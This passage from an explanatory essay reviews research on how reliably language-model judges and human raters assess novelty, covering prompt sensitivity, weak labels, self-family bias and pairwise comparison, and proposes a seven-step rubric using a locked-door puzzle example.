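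### One sentence can change the verdict

Sternlicht and colleagues tested how much a novelty verdict depends on choices that evaluators often make without much thought. They used six judges (GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) and changed one thing at a time: the prompt's wording, access to related papers, the amount of reasoning, the layout of the ideas or the number of calls.

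The labels came from reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Opus 4.6 searched the reviews for passages that praised or disputed a paper's originality, and a PhD student who checked 50 of these passages agreed with it on 47. The novel group contained 154 accepted papers from the top tenth of their research area. Most of each paper's reviewers had praised its originality, and none had disputed it. The other group contained 145 rejected papers from the bottom tenth, with the opposite pattern of comments. The judges read only the abstracts, with the experimental results removed.

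When shown one paper from each group, the judges picked the novel one 74% to 84% of the time. That is well above chance but not very impressive, since the papers came from opposite ends of the conference's ratings.

Judge models often have to rate ideas that other models wrote, so the study also replaced the weak papers with 154 ideas from Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 39.6% to 86.4% across judges, and it also depended heavily on the wording. Here are the results for two of the judges, with ties counted as wrong.

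| What the prompt asked | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which idea is more novel, with a definition of novelty | 77.9% | 86.4% |
| Reviewers judged one idea novel and the other not: which one? | 93.5% | 100% |
| Which idea is novel? | 40.9% | 72.7% |

The last two prompts are nearly identical, but only one mentions the reviewers. Without that mention, GPT-5.4 gave a different verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Opus 4.6 mostly became undecided. Its six answers split evenly on 27% of the pairs, and it chose the generated idea outright for only one pair.

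The 100% doesn't show that Opus 4.6 judges novelty perfectly, because no reviewer had seen the generated ideas and a judge could do well by working out which idea came from a real conference paper. To rule out differences in writing style, the researchers rewrote every idea as a short plan with the same two headings. The wording of the question still affected the results, and GPT-5.4's accuracy on the plain question fell to 22.1%. Writing style is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but a judge may also be able to recognise real papers by how specific their ideas are.

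The same change to the prompt could help one judge and hurt another. One version left out three paragraphs of warnings, including one against giving credit for stringing common methods together. When the judges rated human papers one at a time, removing the warnings raised GPT-5.4's score by 10 points out of 100 and lowered Opus 4.6's by 6.7. When they judged pairs that included a generated idea, all six did worse without the warnings, perhaps because generated ideas often combine common methods. A prompt tested on only one judge, or only on human work, may therefore not work elsewhere.

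### How much depends on the labels

Nobody had reviewed the 154 generated ideas, so Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that each was less novel than the acclaimed paper in its pair. They call this a weak label. The assumption is plausible because Sonnet 4.5, which generated the ideas, was no longer a leading model and had only one attempt, given the name of a research area and no papers to read. Some of the ideas might still have been good.

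The professor's 30 pairs were a check on the labels. They included 25 that Opus 4.6 had got wrong, because a good judge will seem mistaken when the label is bad. The professor didn't know which ideas came from a model or which ones Opus 4.6 had chosen, but picked the human idea all 30 times and considered none of the generated ideas novel. This is good evidence that the labels aren't badly wrong, but it is one person's opinion, and someone who reads a lot of generated text may recognise it without being told.

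The finding that judges are unstable doesn't depend on the labels. If a judge picks the first idea under one wording and the second under another, at least one verdict is wrong, whichever idea is more novel. GPT-5.4 changed its verdict between wordings on more than half of the pairs, counting moves to or from a tie.

A further test, which used no labels, had the judges compare ideas from Opus 4.5 with ideas from the weaker Sonnet 4.5, as a developer might when choosing between two systems. As a judge, Sonnet 4.5 preferred Opus 4.5's ideas in 38.3% of pairs with the standard prompt and in 66.9% with the prompt about reviewers, so its preferred system depended on the wording. The three GPT judges' totals were steadier, moving by at most 7.1 points in this test and a similar one. But totals can hide a lot of instability, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Across both tests, changing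 the wording altered about a quarter to a third of the individual verdicts on average.

The prompts differ in what they request. One tells the judge to predict what reviewers thought, and another tells it to give its own opinion. "Novel" also has several reasonable meanings, so some of the instability may be the rating indeterminacy that Guerdan and colleagues describe. The judges would then be less at fault, but an evaluator who picked one wording and reported the result as a system's novelty would still have a score that depends on that wording.

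### More papers and more reasoning

Sternlicht and colleagues tried to improve the judges by showing them five abstracts of related papers for each idea. This helped some judges, by up to 16 points, but not others. Reducing the judges' reasoning lowered their performance by at most 7 points and sometimes improved it.

To find out why related papers helped so little, the researchers read ten cases in which adding the papers had changed GPT-5.4's verdict from correct to wrong. In one case, the generated idea was to learn representations of taste and smell from their links with images, language, sound and molecular structure. Without related papers, GPT-5.4 rated the idea as not novel, describing it as a broad combination of known components. With five papers in the prompt, it rated the idea as novel on the grounds that none of them covered all of it.

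In other cases, the papers made the model's judgments too harsh. The model matched each part of an idea to a different paper and judged the combination not new, even when the reviewers had praised it.

In both kinds of case, GPT-5.4 seems to have treated five papers as the whole reference set. The prompt probably encouraged this by defining novelty relative to the papers provided. The search may also have missed close rivals, because it excluded anything published in the six months or so before the submission deadline to avoid finding early copies of the papers being judged.

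A better search didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than any of the six judges, could search the research archive without limit. It scored 78 out of 100, 11 points below Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. Two systems built to judge novelty scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest ordinary prompt. One of them, the Idea Novelty Checker, gives its judge ten carefully ranked papers and a set of worked examples.

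### When experts prefer the other idea

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria tested language models as judges of research questions, which have no method or results to distract from their novelty. Their collection, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions that researchers pursued in 746 published computer-science papers. Six models read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five questions of their own. Two judge models then scored all the questions for non-obviousness. Two experts used the same criterion to compare the human question with GPT-5.5's best one in 50 cases, without knowing which was which.

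| Rater | Preferred GPT-5.5 | Preferred the human question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases and the judge models agreed with each other in 52%, but an expert and a judge model agreed in only 22% to 40%.

Part of the judges' preference may come from the scoring method. GPT-5.5 won a case if the judge scored any of its five questions above the single human one. A judge that scored all six at random, with no ties, would pick GPT-5.5 five times out of six (83%), about as often as Gemini did. This doesn't explain why the experts preferred the human questions. Gemini had also reconstructed the "human" questions from the papers, so they weren't entirely human, though people had chosen to pursue them.

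The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow, often a small change to one of the background papers. A simple text comparison didn't show this: the human questions were slightly closer to the background papers. But when Gemini scored how much each question depended on a single source, from 0 to 3, GPT-5.5's questions averaged 1.35 and the human questions 0.47. Gemini could apparently detect the fault when asked about it directly, but hadn't given it enough weight when judging non-obviousness.

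### Judges that avoid the ends of the scale

A rubric for inventiveness usually needs a judge to rate a single run on a scale. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) tested seven language models on this kind of rating with RINoBench, a set of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. Reviewers had scored each paper's novelty and significance, and Schopf and Färber converted these scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). They left out papers on which the reviewers differed by more than one point. The models received the five-point rubric, a summary of each idea, and the titles and abstracts of related papers, about 25 per idea on average.

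The best model, GPT-5, scored 17.2 out of 100 on a measure that gives each of the five ratings equal weight. The seven models mostly gave 3s and 4s. None gave a 1 to any of the 15 test ideas that deserved it, and only two ever correctly gave a 5.

Schopf and Färber note that the models' ratings were usually close to the reviewers', with an average error of 0.93 to 1.04 points. Giving every idea a 3 would have produced a smaller average error, 0.86, because most of the ideas deserved a 2, 3 or 4. A judge that stays near the middle is of little use to an evaluator who wants to find the rare inventive run.

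The models' explanations were much better than their ratings. Another model judged that GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. GPT-5 also made many extra points, so it had a good chance of including the right ones. Apparently the models could list the relevant considerations but not weigh them as the reviewers had. A sensible explanation is therefore not much reason to trust the rating that comes with it.

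These were 2024 and 2025 models, and the limited evidence gives little reason to think newer ones do better. In the study by Sternlicht and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than the best of the older judges, even with unlimited searches. Sinhahajari and colleagues also used newer judges, which mostly disagreed with the experts.

### Correcting for harsh and lenient judges

Beaty and colleagues used three language models to judge the 24 parts of AGC-Bench that need a judge, and two of the three rated each response. If one model tends to give higher scores than the others, a response can get an unfair advantage just because that model happened to rate it.

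Their correction estimates each judge's severity along with the quality of each response. In simplified form, the model behind it is

P(the judge gives *k* or more) = σ(α × (θ − β))

Here θ is the quality of the response, β is the quality at which this judge has a 50% chance of giving a rating of at least *k*, and α is how sharply the judge distinguishes good responses from bad ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. Each judge has its own α, and its own β for each rating.

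If α is 1 and a response has a quality of 0.5, a harsh judge whose threshold for a rating of 4 is a quality of 1 will give it at least a 4 with a probability of σ(−0.5), or 38%. For a lenient judge whose threshold is 0, the probability is σ(0.5), or 62%. The correction therefore treats a 4 from the harsh judge as better evidence of quality. In AGC-Bench, GPT-4.1 mini was the lenient judge, with thresholds typically about 0.9 standard deviations of quality below those of Gemini 3 Flash.

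The correction hardly changed the order of the 83 models that Beaty and colleagues tested, and the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.95. Like averaging, the correction can't remove a preference that all the judges share.

Beaty and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, AGC-Judge, on 48,299 of the corrected ratings. Its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the panel's on familiar kinds of test, and 0.83 with the judges' ratings on three tests it hadn't been trained on. AGC-Judge makes ratings like the panel's much cheaper to obtain, but these strong correlations show only that it agrees with other models. If the panel's ratings of creativity are wrong, a model that closely reproduces them will be wrong too.

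AGC-Judge's creativity ratings of 718 short stories, written by people, GPT-3 and GPT-4, correlated less with human ratings (0.65) than with those of another GPT judge (0.80). The human raters considered GPT-4's stories about as creative as the human ones, with averages of 2.94 and 2.93 out of 5. AGC-Judge rated GPT-4's stories 0.51 higher, and the other judge rated them 0.83 higher. Both judges seem to favor GPT-4's writing in a way the human raters didn't.

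### Judges that match human annotators

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked the judge models in *CreativityPrism* against human ratings before using them. Five of the project's eight creativity tasks need a judge model. For most of these five, three computer-science researchers rated a sample of the responses, while the story-writing task already had expert ratings.

The check tests whether a judge model could replace one of the annotators. Each comparison leaves out one annotator and compares that person and the model with the remaining annotators. The model wins if it is at least about as close to them as the left-out annotator is, and it passes the test if it wins more than half of the comparisons. Every judge that Hou and colleagues tested this way and kept in the project passed, including those for unusual uses of everyday objects, the originality of stories and the novelty of mathematical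 solutions.

Agreement with human annotators is better evidence than agreement among models, but a model doesn't have to be very accurate to match people who often disagree. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other on most of the ratings, with a kappa of 0.45 for the novelty of mathematical solutions and 0.40 for one kind of originality in stories.

If a judge failed, Hou and colleagues tried another model, then an average of two models, then the original task's own judge. They dropped ratings if the annotators agreed too little or no judge passed. This is a sensible way to build a test, but the passing results don't show how well a judge would do on a new task. The samples were also small, as the researchers acknowledge.

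### Why the findings clash

The results conflict partly because the studies compared the judges with different things. AGC-Judge's 0.97 is its agreement with the panel whose ratings it was trained on. The CreativityPrism judges only had to match an ordinary annotator on a filtered set of tasks. RINoBench and RQ-Bench compared judges with reviewers and experts in assessing research, where even people find novelty hard to judge.

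The reference set may explain some of the rest. Hou and colleagues found that a model's scores on different measures of novelty were often only weakly related, which they attribute to each task judging novelty against a different reference set. In their mathematics task, a solution is novel if it differs from the known solutions listed in the problem. Bhushan and colleagues' GPT-5 judge, whose ratings correlated with people's at 0.732, only had to compare each attempt with the same agent's earlier ones. A model judging whether a research idea is new to the world has no such list, so it has to rely on its memory of the literature or on the few papers that a search finds.

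This suggests that judge models do better when they can see everything that counts as earlier work, such as the agent's previous attempts, than when they have to decide whether an idea is new to the world. Examples of what deserves a 1 or a 5 may also help. Both are inferences from studies that used different models, tasks and measures, and no study here tested them directly.

There is also evidence against these inferences. The RINoBench judges had about 25 related papers and a rubric, and still did badly. The Idea Novelty Checker had papers and examples, and did worse than a plain prompt. If the first inference is right, giving a judge only some of the earlier work must be much less useful than giving it everything, as GPT-5.4's mistakes with five abstracts suggest. The case for anchor examples is weaker, because the only system known to have used worked examples did badly, though it differed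 from the plain prompt in many other ways. The task of finding unusual uses for everyday objects is a partial counterexample, because its judge passed without a complete list of known uses.

An experiment could separate these explanations if the evaluators controlled the whole history of a problem. They could invent a new game like the locked door, keep it private, and record every attempt. Any method that was not in the records would then also be new to the world. The same judge would rate the same new runs with no records, with the five most similar records, and with all the records, both with and without anchor examples and under several wordings of the question. Some of the new runs should repeat an old method with different keystrokes, so that the evaluators know the right answer for those runs in advance.

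If the inference is right, giving the judge the full records should make it more accurate and less sensitive to wording, and giving it only five records should help much less. If the full records make no difference, Bhushan and colleagues' judge probably did well for another reason, such as its unusually detailed instructions.

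## How to build a more reliable rubric

Much of the disagreement over the locked door comes from things the evaluator never specified or checked. A better procedure can remove a good part of it, though no rubric will make everyone agree about the crate. The steps below first use evidence to settle the questions it can answer, so that raters use their judgement only on the rest.

1. Decide whether the approach is feasible and legitimate, as pass or fail.
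2. State the reference set, its date and the level of description.
3. Turn whatever raters can observe into checkable items.
4. Keep one judged rating, for novelty, with anchor examples.
5. Use several blind raters who have practised on other runs.
6. Plant cases with known answers among the real runs.
7. Publish the spread of ratings, and let raters answer "cannot rate".

The evidence for this procedure comes from separate studies of its parts, and many of those studies involved rating something other than an agent's inventiveness. Bhushan and colleagues' rubric for Kaggle competitions is probably the closest published example, and it includes most of the steps in some form.

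### Step 1: Pass or fail on feasibility and legitimacy

Many rubrics add up separate scores, so high novelty can make up for an idea that doesn't work. *Caesar* (Liang, Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2026) compared a web-research agent of the same name with six others. One challenge was to invent a completely original business, and three judge models scored each answer from 1 to 10 on how new, useful and surprising it was.

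An answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.89 for novelty, 9.22 for surprise and 2.33 for usefulness. On this scale, a 2 means counter-productive and a 3 means flawed or superficial. Its total of 20.44 was still higher than the 17.23 given to an answer that scored 6.78 for usefulness. With a pass mark of 5 for usefulness, the Sonnet answer would have failed before anyone considered its novelty.

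Multiplying the scores is a milder remedy. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) multiplies novelty by usefulness, and its judges gave a zero to any idea irrelevant to the task. But a pass mark is easier to explain, and it suits legitimacy better because an approach is usually either allowed or not.

For the locked door, the evaluator can test feasibility by running the agent again with a new code. The test also needs a minimum result, because InnoGym's useless cell-image program would pass if it only had to run. To settle legitimacy, the evaluator has to write down the room's purpose before the runs. The crate approach passes if the purpose is to get past the door by any means the game allows, but fails if the purpose is to find the code. Either choice is defensible, and the evaluator makes it once, in public, so the raters don't each have to guess.

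However, a pass mark can exclude many attempts. Bhushan and colleagues analysed only solutions that ran and produced a valid score, which were 45.0% of GPT-5's attempts and 26.2% of Qwen3-32B's. Some of the excluded attempts may have had good ideas but failed because of a bug. Raters can still rate the novelty of failed runs, as long as the evaluator publishes those ratings separately and keeps them out of the averages.

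### Step 2: Say what counts as already known

For the locked door, the statement might read: "Published guides to code-breaking games, and recordings of 30 people playing this room, up to 1 December 2026. Compare methods, not individual keystrokes." This removes the disagreement between a rater who has seen the crate trick in a video game and one who hasn't, because neither rater's memory counts.

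The date matters because earlier work keeps turning up. If someone later finds a guide that describes the crate trick, the old rating is still correct for the old collection, and the evaluator can issue a new rating. Whether the method was new to the agent needs a separate rating, based on a reference set of the agent's own earlier runs.

The level of description is harder to enforce, since raters tend to notice differences in wording and style. Bhushan and colleagues had a language model summarise both the agents' code and the human code with the same prompt before searching for similar solutions, so that the search would compare methods rather than coding styles. Raters could do much the same with a fixed form, describing in one sentence what information the agent used in each run and what it did with it.

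Building the collection probably takes more work than any other part of the procedure. The collection will never be complete, so a novelty rating remains an upper limit on how novel an approach is. The evaluator also chooses what goes into the collection, and can make the crate look more or less original by excluding or including video games.

### Step 3: Turn what raters can observe into items

A rater who has to judge "good use of evidence" may be thinking of almost anything. It is much easier to agree on whether the light guided the agent's entries, especially if the rubric describes each score:

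- 2: the agent kept or changed digits according to the count at least three times.
- 1: the agent's notes mention the light, but its entries don't follow it.
- 0: neither.

Run B gets a 2 and run A gets a 0, and a rater can point to the entries that prove it.

Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) used items like this in *Agent-ValueBench* to find out which of two conflicting values an agent favours, such as care for others or loyalty to a group. For each of 4,335 tasks, they prepared two sample runs in advance, one for each value, with checkpoints where the agent's behaviour would show the difference. A language model turned every checkpoint into at least one item with descriptions for 0, 1 and 2. The items were then frozen, and the judge model had to apply them exactly as written, cite the steps it relied on, and give more weight to what the agent did than to its stated reasoning.

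To check the judge, three psychologists scored 100 runs with the same frozen items. Across 1,080 items, the human and model scores matched exactly 91.8% of the time. The average error was 0.09 points, so nearly all the mismatches must have been one point. In the most common mismatch, the model gave a 2 where people gave a 1. One possible reason is that the psychologists had instructions to choose the lower defensible score when the evidence was ambiguous, while the judge model's published instructions contain no such rule.

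The 91.8% agreement isn't corrected for chance, and it would be less impressive if most items were obvious 0s or 2s. It is still much higher than the agreement judge models usually reach on novelty.

Rubric items are probably easier to write for values than for inventions. Dong and colleagues knew both values they were looking for, and they designed each task so that the agent's actions would show which one it chose. In an inventive run, the agent may do something that nobody wrote an item for, like the crate trick in run C.

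For this reason, the items work better as an agreed description of the run that raters consult when they judge its novelty. It would be a mistake to add them up and call the total "inventiveness". The list can end with an open question about whether the agent did anything important that no item covers. The answers won't be comparable between runs, but the evaluator can use them to decide what to add to the next version.

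Good items also take a lot of work. Psychologists proofread all 4,335 of Dong and colleagues' rubrics, repaired 327 and rewrote 46.

### Step 4: Keep one judged rating, with anchor examples

Raters still have to judge how far an approach departs from everything in the reference set. *Caesar* splits that judgement into several scores, including "new" and "surprising", and its rubric describes five bands for each. The bands for "new" run from a generic cliché through a clever remix to a genuine invention. "Surprising" is meant to separately measure whether someone could have predicted the answer from the question.

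The judges hardly distinguished "new" from "surprising". Across the 35 full-length answers, the average scores for new and surprising differed by only 0.36 points on average, compared with 1.00 for new and useful. Perhaps the judges couldn't separate them, or perhaps the agents' new ideas also happened to be surprising. In either case, adding all three scores counts nearly the same thing twice.

In *Decoupled Analysis-Judging*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed the judge's input but not the scale. Their system, CreaEval, scores responses to a six-step creativity test based on an imagined future. The respondent lists problems, picks one, proposes solutions, writes criteria for choosing between them, applies the criteria and develops the winning solution into a plan. One language model goes through the response step by step and extracts evidence for each quality in the rubric. Another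 model assigns the scores from that evidence, without seeing the response.

The test of CreaEval used 200 responses that two people had scored with a reliability of 0.84. It measured agreement with a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| One model scores the response directly | 0.24 |
| One model fills in a table of evidence and scores it | 0.21 |
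| A model fine-tuned on human scores | 0.47 |
| CreaEval without its memory of earlier steps | 0.49 |
| CreaEval | 0.64 |

The second row suggests that writing down evidence doesn't help much unless a separate model does the scoring. Agreement on the originality of the proposed solutions rose from 0.32 with direct scoring to 0.70. Agreement was highest, at 0.94, on a nearly mechanical check of whether the respondent had applied the criteria correctly, but only 0.44 to 0.54 on the qualities of the final plan. The improvement requires about three times as many tokens as direct scoring and takes nearly six times as long, typically 173 seconds per response instead of 30.

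In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the "evidence" about a chosen problem includes phrases such as "a minor issue", which is already a verdict, so the first model is doing some of the judging. The second model also can't assess anything that the first one left out. If the summary of run C didn't mention the crate, the judge wouldn't know how the agent got past the door. A rater of agents' runs should work from the evidence but be free to check the record.

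The bands in *Caesar* define what each score means, and CreaEval requires the judge to look at the relevant facts before scoring. An evaluator could do both, using one novelty scale instead of two.

The scale also needs anchor examples. The Idea Novelty Checker did badly despite its worked examples, but Bhushan and colleagues tested the value of examples more directly by removing one part of their judge's prompt at a time. Without the examples, the judge's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.732 to 0.684, a bigger drop than from removing the rules for borderline cases (0.699) or the step-by-step procedure (0.712). The effect is small, but examples take little work to write.

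Here is a possible scale for the locked door, with invented anchors.

| Novelty | Meaning | Anchor example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The reference set contains the same method | Tries every code, counting down from 9999 |
| 1 | A known method, adapted to this room | Searches digit by digit using the click of the lock, because the light is broken |
| 2 | A combination of known methods that isn't in the set | Stacks crates to reach a high keypad, then searches digit by digit |
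| 3 | Nothing in the set is close | Sets off a fire alarm that unlocks every door |

The scale measures distance from known methods, not merit, so a strange but mediocre trick can get a 3 while a brilliant combination gets a 2. Raters may also focus too much on the anchors' surface details and give a 2 to anything that involves stacking crates. It helps to record a reason with each anchor and to choose anchors that look nothing like one another.

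### Comparing runs in pairs

Some evaluators avoid scales and ask which of two runs is more inventive. Raters then don't have to agree on what a score of 2 means, and it doesn't matter if one rater is harsher than the others. They also have to choose one run, which avoids many of the ties that Girrbach and colleagues found when judge models rated answers one at a time.

The *Bradley–Terry model* turns these choices into scores. Each run has a strength θ, and the chance that a rater prefers run *i* to run *j* is

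P(*i* beats *j*) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

Evaluators often report the logarithm of the strength, s = ln θ, which gives

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

If run C scores 1.1 more than run B, it is about three times as strong, because e^1.1 is about 3. Raters should then prefer C 75% of the time. With a gap of 2.2, they should prefer it 90% of the time. Software finds the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely.

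Researchers in educational assessment call this comparative judgement, and use it for essays and other work that is hard to mark. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert et al., 2019) looked at 49 such assessments. Reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 took 26 to 37. So the method can be very reliable, but it takes raters a lot of work. With 100 runs and 14 comparisons for each, raters have to judge 700 pairs and read 1,400 records, while five raters who each scored every run once would read 500.

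The scores are also only relative. Adding 5 to every run's score changes none of the probabilities, so the scores can't show whether the best run in the batch was inventive or only more inventive than the others. An evaluator can fix this by including the anchor runs in the comparisons and seeing where the other runs fall between them.

A single ranking can hide disagreement too. Suppose most raters prefer run C to run B for its originality, run B to run D for its reasoning, and run D to run C for its economy, all by the same margin. The ranking model will give the three runs equal scores, as if nobody had a preference. Paired comparison also doesn't correct a bias that all the raters share, such as a preference for long notes. A judge model's verdict on a pair can also change with the wording of the question.

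*Caesar* includes a small study of this kind. In it, 23 people made 112 comparisons between Caesar's answers and those of its strongest rival, Gemini 3 Deep Research, and preferred Caesar's 63 times. If people had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. The judge models had put Caesar ahead on all five challenges, but people reversed that verdict on two of them, preferring Gemini's new emotion by 18 to 5 and its business idea by 15 to 7. Liang and colleagues see the study as support for their judge models, but these reversals make the support seem weak to me.

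### Step 5: Use several blind raters who have practised

Averaging several raters' scores reduces random error, but the number of raters needed depends heavily on the task. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, five trained judges rated the novelty of ideas, and their average had a reliability of 0.83. In *CLIN* (2026), five annotators rated the originality of short Persian literary texts, and their average had a reliability of only 0.395. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single rater's reliability is about 0.49 for the ideas and 0.12 for the texts, so rating the texts with a reliability of 0.80 would take about 31 annotators.

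Part of the gap in agreement comes from the measures, since the one in *CLIN* counts differences in harshness as disagreement and the other doesn't. Giving irrelevant ideas a zero may also have helped the judges of ideas agree, because everyone can agree on which ideas are irrelevant. An evaluator can't tell in advance which of these cases a new rubric will resemble, so it makes sense to try it on a small batch first.

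Raters can also practise on the same batch. Dong and colleagues' psychologists scored a set of practice cases that didn't count towards the results. Practice reveals misreadings of the rubric early, but every rater can also pick up the trainer's opinion of the crate, which raises their agreement without making their ratings more accurate.

Blind raters don't know which model produced a run, what score it got or how others rated it. Evaluators sometimes disguise the style too. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* had GPT-4.1 rewrite every idea in about 100 words of plain prose. *Caesar* also standardised the answers that people compared, but each came with a model-written paragraph meant to persuade a sceptical reader that the idea was creative, so the raters were partly judging that argument. For agents' runs, removing the names and keeping the full record is safer,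 because a rewritten summary may omit the action that made a run inventive.

Removing names doesn't always stop judge models from favouring their own family. Liang and colleagues found that on anonymous full-length answers, the Gemini judge scored its own family 1.35 points higher than the other judges did, and the Claude judge favoured its own family by 0.98. Bhushan and colleagues tested their GPT-5 judge for this bias and didn't find it. Since the bias evidently varies, the cautious choice is to use judges from several companies and leave out any that share a family with the agent.

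The evaluator also needs to choose a rule for combining the ratings before seeing them. Suppose each rater labels 10% of ordinary runs and 80% of inventive runs as inventive, and the raters' mistakes are independent. The last two columns show the results of applying each rule to 1,000 runs, of which 20 are inventive.

| Rule for giving credit | Ordinary runs credited | Inventive runs credited | Wrong credits | Right credits |
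|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater says yes | 10% | 80% | 98 | 16 |
| Either of two says yes | 19% | 96% | 186 | 19 |
| Both of two say yes | 1% | 64% | 10 | 13 |
| At least two of three say yes | 2.8% | 90% | 27 | 18 |

The "either" rule finds nearly every invention but also credits many ordinary runs. That is fine for an evaluator who plans to recheck all 205 credited runs, but it would make a published count of an agent's inventions misleading. The "both" rule is much better for a published count, even though it misses a third of the inventions. Adding a third rater and taking the majority is a good compromise if the evaluator has the resources.

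These figures depend on the raters making different mistakes. If two raters wrongly credit exactly the same runs, 10% of ordinary runs still receive credit even when both raters must say yes. Bhushan and colleagues used a majority vote among three annotators and settled ties themselves, so they decided some of the hardest cases.

### Step 6: Plant cases with known answers

Raters can agree and still be wrong. To check their accuracy, the evaluator mixes a few runs with known answers in with the real ones and doesn't tell the raters which they are. Three kinds of known-answer run are useful in the locked-door case.

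| Planted run | What it contains | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook method | The digit-by-digit search, copied from a guide in the reference set | Novelty 0 |
| Old method reworded | The same search, starting from the last digit, with notes about "listening to the lock's heartbeat" | Novelty 0 |
| Solution to the wrong task | A clever way of opening a safe in another room, which does nothing to this door | Fails step 1 |

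A rater who gives the reworded search a 2 is responding to its wording. The wrong-task run tests whether a rater rewards a solution just for being different. Bhushan and colleagues' scale did, with wrong-task solutions averaging 2.39.

Dong and colleagues used a similar control on their checkpoints. In real runs, the checkpoints an agent passed indicated the same value as its rubric scores 90.6% of the time. Agreement fell to 12.8% when they swapped the checkpoints of the two values, and was 39.5% with random labels. If agreement had stayed high after the swap, the checkpoints would have been measuring something other than the values, such as how much the agent did.

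A handful of planted runs isn't enough to show that a rater is reliable. A rater who is fooled by 20% of reworded methods will still judge all of them correctly about a third of the time if there are five planted runs (0.8⁵), and about 1% of the time if there are twenty. But adding twenty planted runs to a batch of 100 real ones means a sixth of the raters' work produces no ratings of real runs, and raters who spot the planted runs may take more care only on those.

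These three cases catch raters who give too much credit. Catching raters who give too little is harder because it requires a run that is certainly new. One option is to remove a known method from the raters' copy of the reference set, then plant a run that uses it. The method now counts as new under the stated rule, so a rater who calls it old is relying on memory instead of the reference set, which step 2 was meant to prevent.

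### Step 7: Publish the spread, and allow "cannot rate"

If five raters give one run novelty ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1, and another run 3, 3, 3, 0 and 0, both runs average 1.8. The raters generally agree that the first run is mildly novel, but they disagree about whether the second is a real invention or an old trick. A reader who sees only the averages will think the runs are alike.

It also helps to know why raters disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates differences in how people interpret a task from lapses of attention and from having to pick one rating when several seem reasonable. The evaluator can check for lapses by asking the same rater again a week later, and for forced choices by letting raters mark every rating they would accept. Any remaining disagreement probably reflects real differences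 of interpretation, which adding more raters won't remove.

Raters also need a way to decline to judge a case. When Dong and colleagues had six psychologists identify which value each sample run was meant to express, the options included "unable to determine", which the psychologists chose in 45 of 1,440 cases. Accuracy was 93.8% if those cases count as wrong and 96.8% without them. Reporting both figures is easy and prevents raters from raising their accuracy by declining difficult cases.

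The same benchmark had no such option, so its judge model had to give every item a 0, 1 or 2 even if the relevant choice never came up in the run. A 0 can therefore mean that the agent had a chance to show the value and didn't, or that it had no chance. An agent that never moves a crate because the room has none shouldn't get the same score as one that ignored a pile of crates.

The main drawback of this step is that it makes the results harder to use. A leaderboard needs one number per agent, not a list like "3, 3, 3, 0, 0" with reasons attached. An evaluator can put the average on the leaderboard and link to the full ratings, but most people won't click the link.

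### The finished rubric at the locked door

Here the evaluator has stated that the purpose is to get past the door by any means the game allows, with no limit on the number of entries. The reference set is the one from step 2, and nobody in its 30 recordings moved a crate.

| Question | Run A: every code | Run B: digit by digit | Run C: crate | Run D: lucky guess | Where judgement remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
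| Does the approach work with a new code? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None, after a rerun |
| Is it legitimate? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In choosing the purpose |
| Did the light guide the entries? (0–2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Very little |
| Did the agent use anything besides the keypad? | No | No | Yes | No | None |
| Does it pass an eight-digit door within 100 actions? | No | Yes | Yes, if there is a crate | No | In choosing the test |
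| Is the method in the reference set? | Yes | Yes | No | No method found | In deciding what counts as the same method |
| Novelty (0–3) | 0 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | Cannot rate | Yes |

The first question rules out the lucky guess, a clear improvement on a score that ranked it joint first. Run A passes but earns no points for novelty. Raters can still differ by a point on run B, depending on whether they count working out the light as adapting a known method. They can also differ on run C, because wedging an object against something is a familiar idea, even if nobody in the recordings tried it on this door.

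The two raters who gave the crate a 4 and a 1 would now probably be a point apart, partly because the evaluator makes some of the decisions for them. If the stated purpose were to find the code, run C would fail at the second question, and its novelty rating would appear only in a separate list. If the reference set included a video game in which players wedge doors with crates, run C's novelty rating would fall to 0 or 1. A reader who disagrees with the choice of purpose or reference set can see that choice and work out how a different one would change the result.

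The table has no total row. Run C's method differs more from what people had done before, and run B's method works in rooms without crates. An evaluator who wants to name one winner still has to say which of those matters more.
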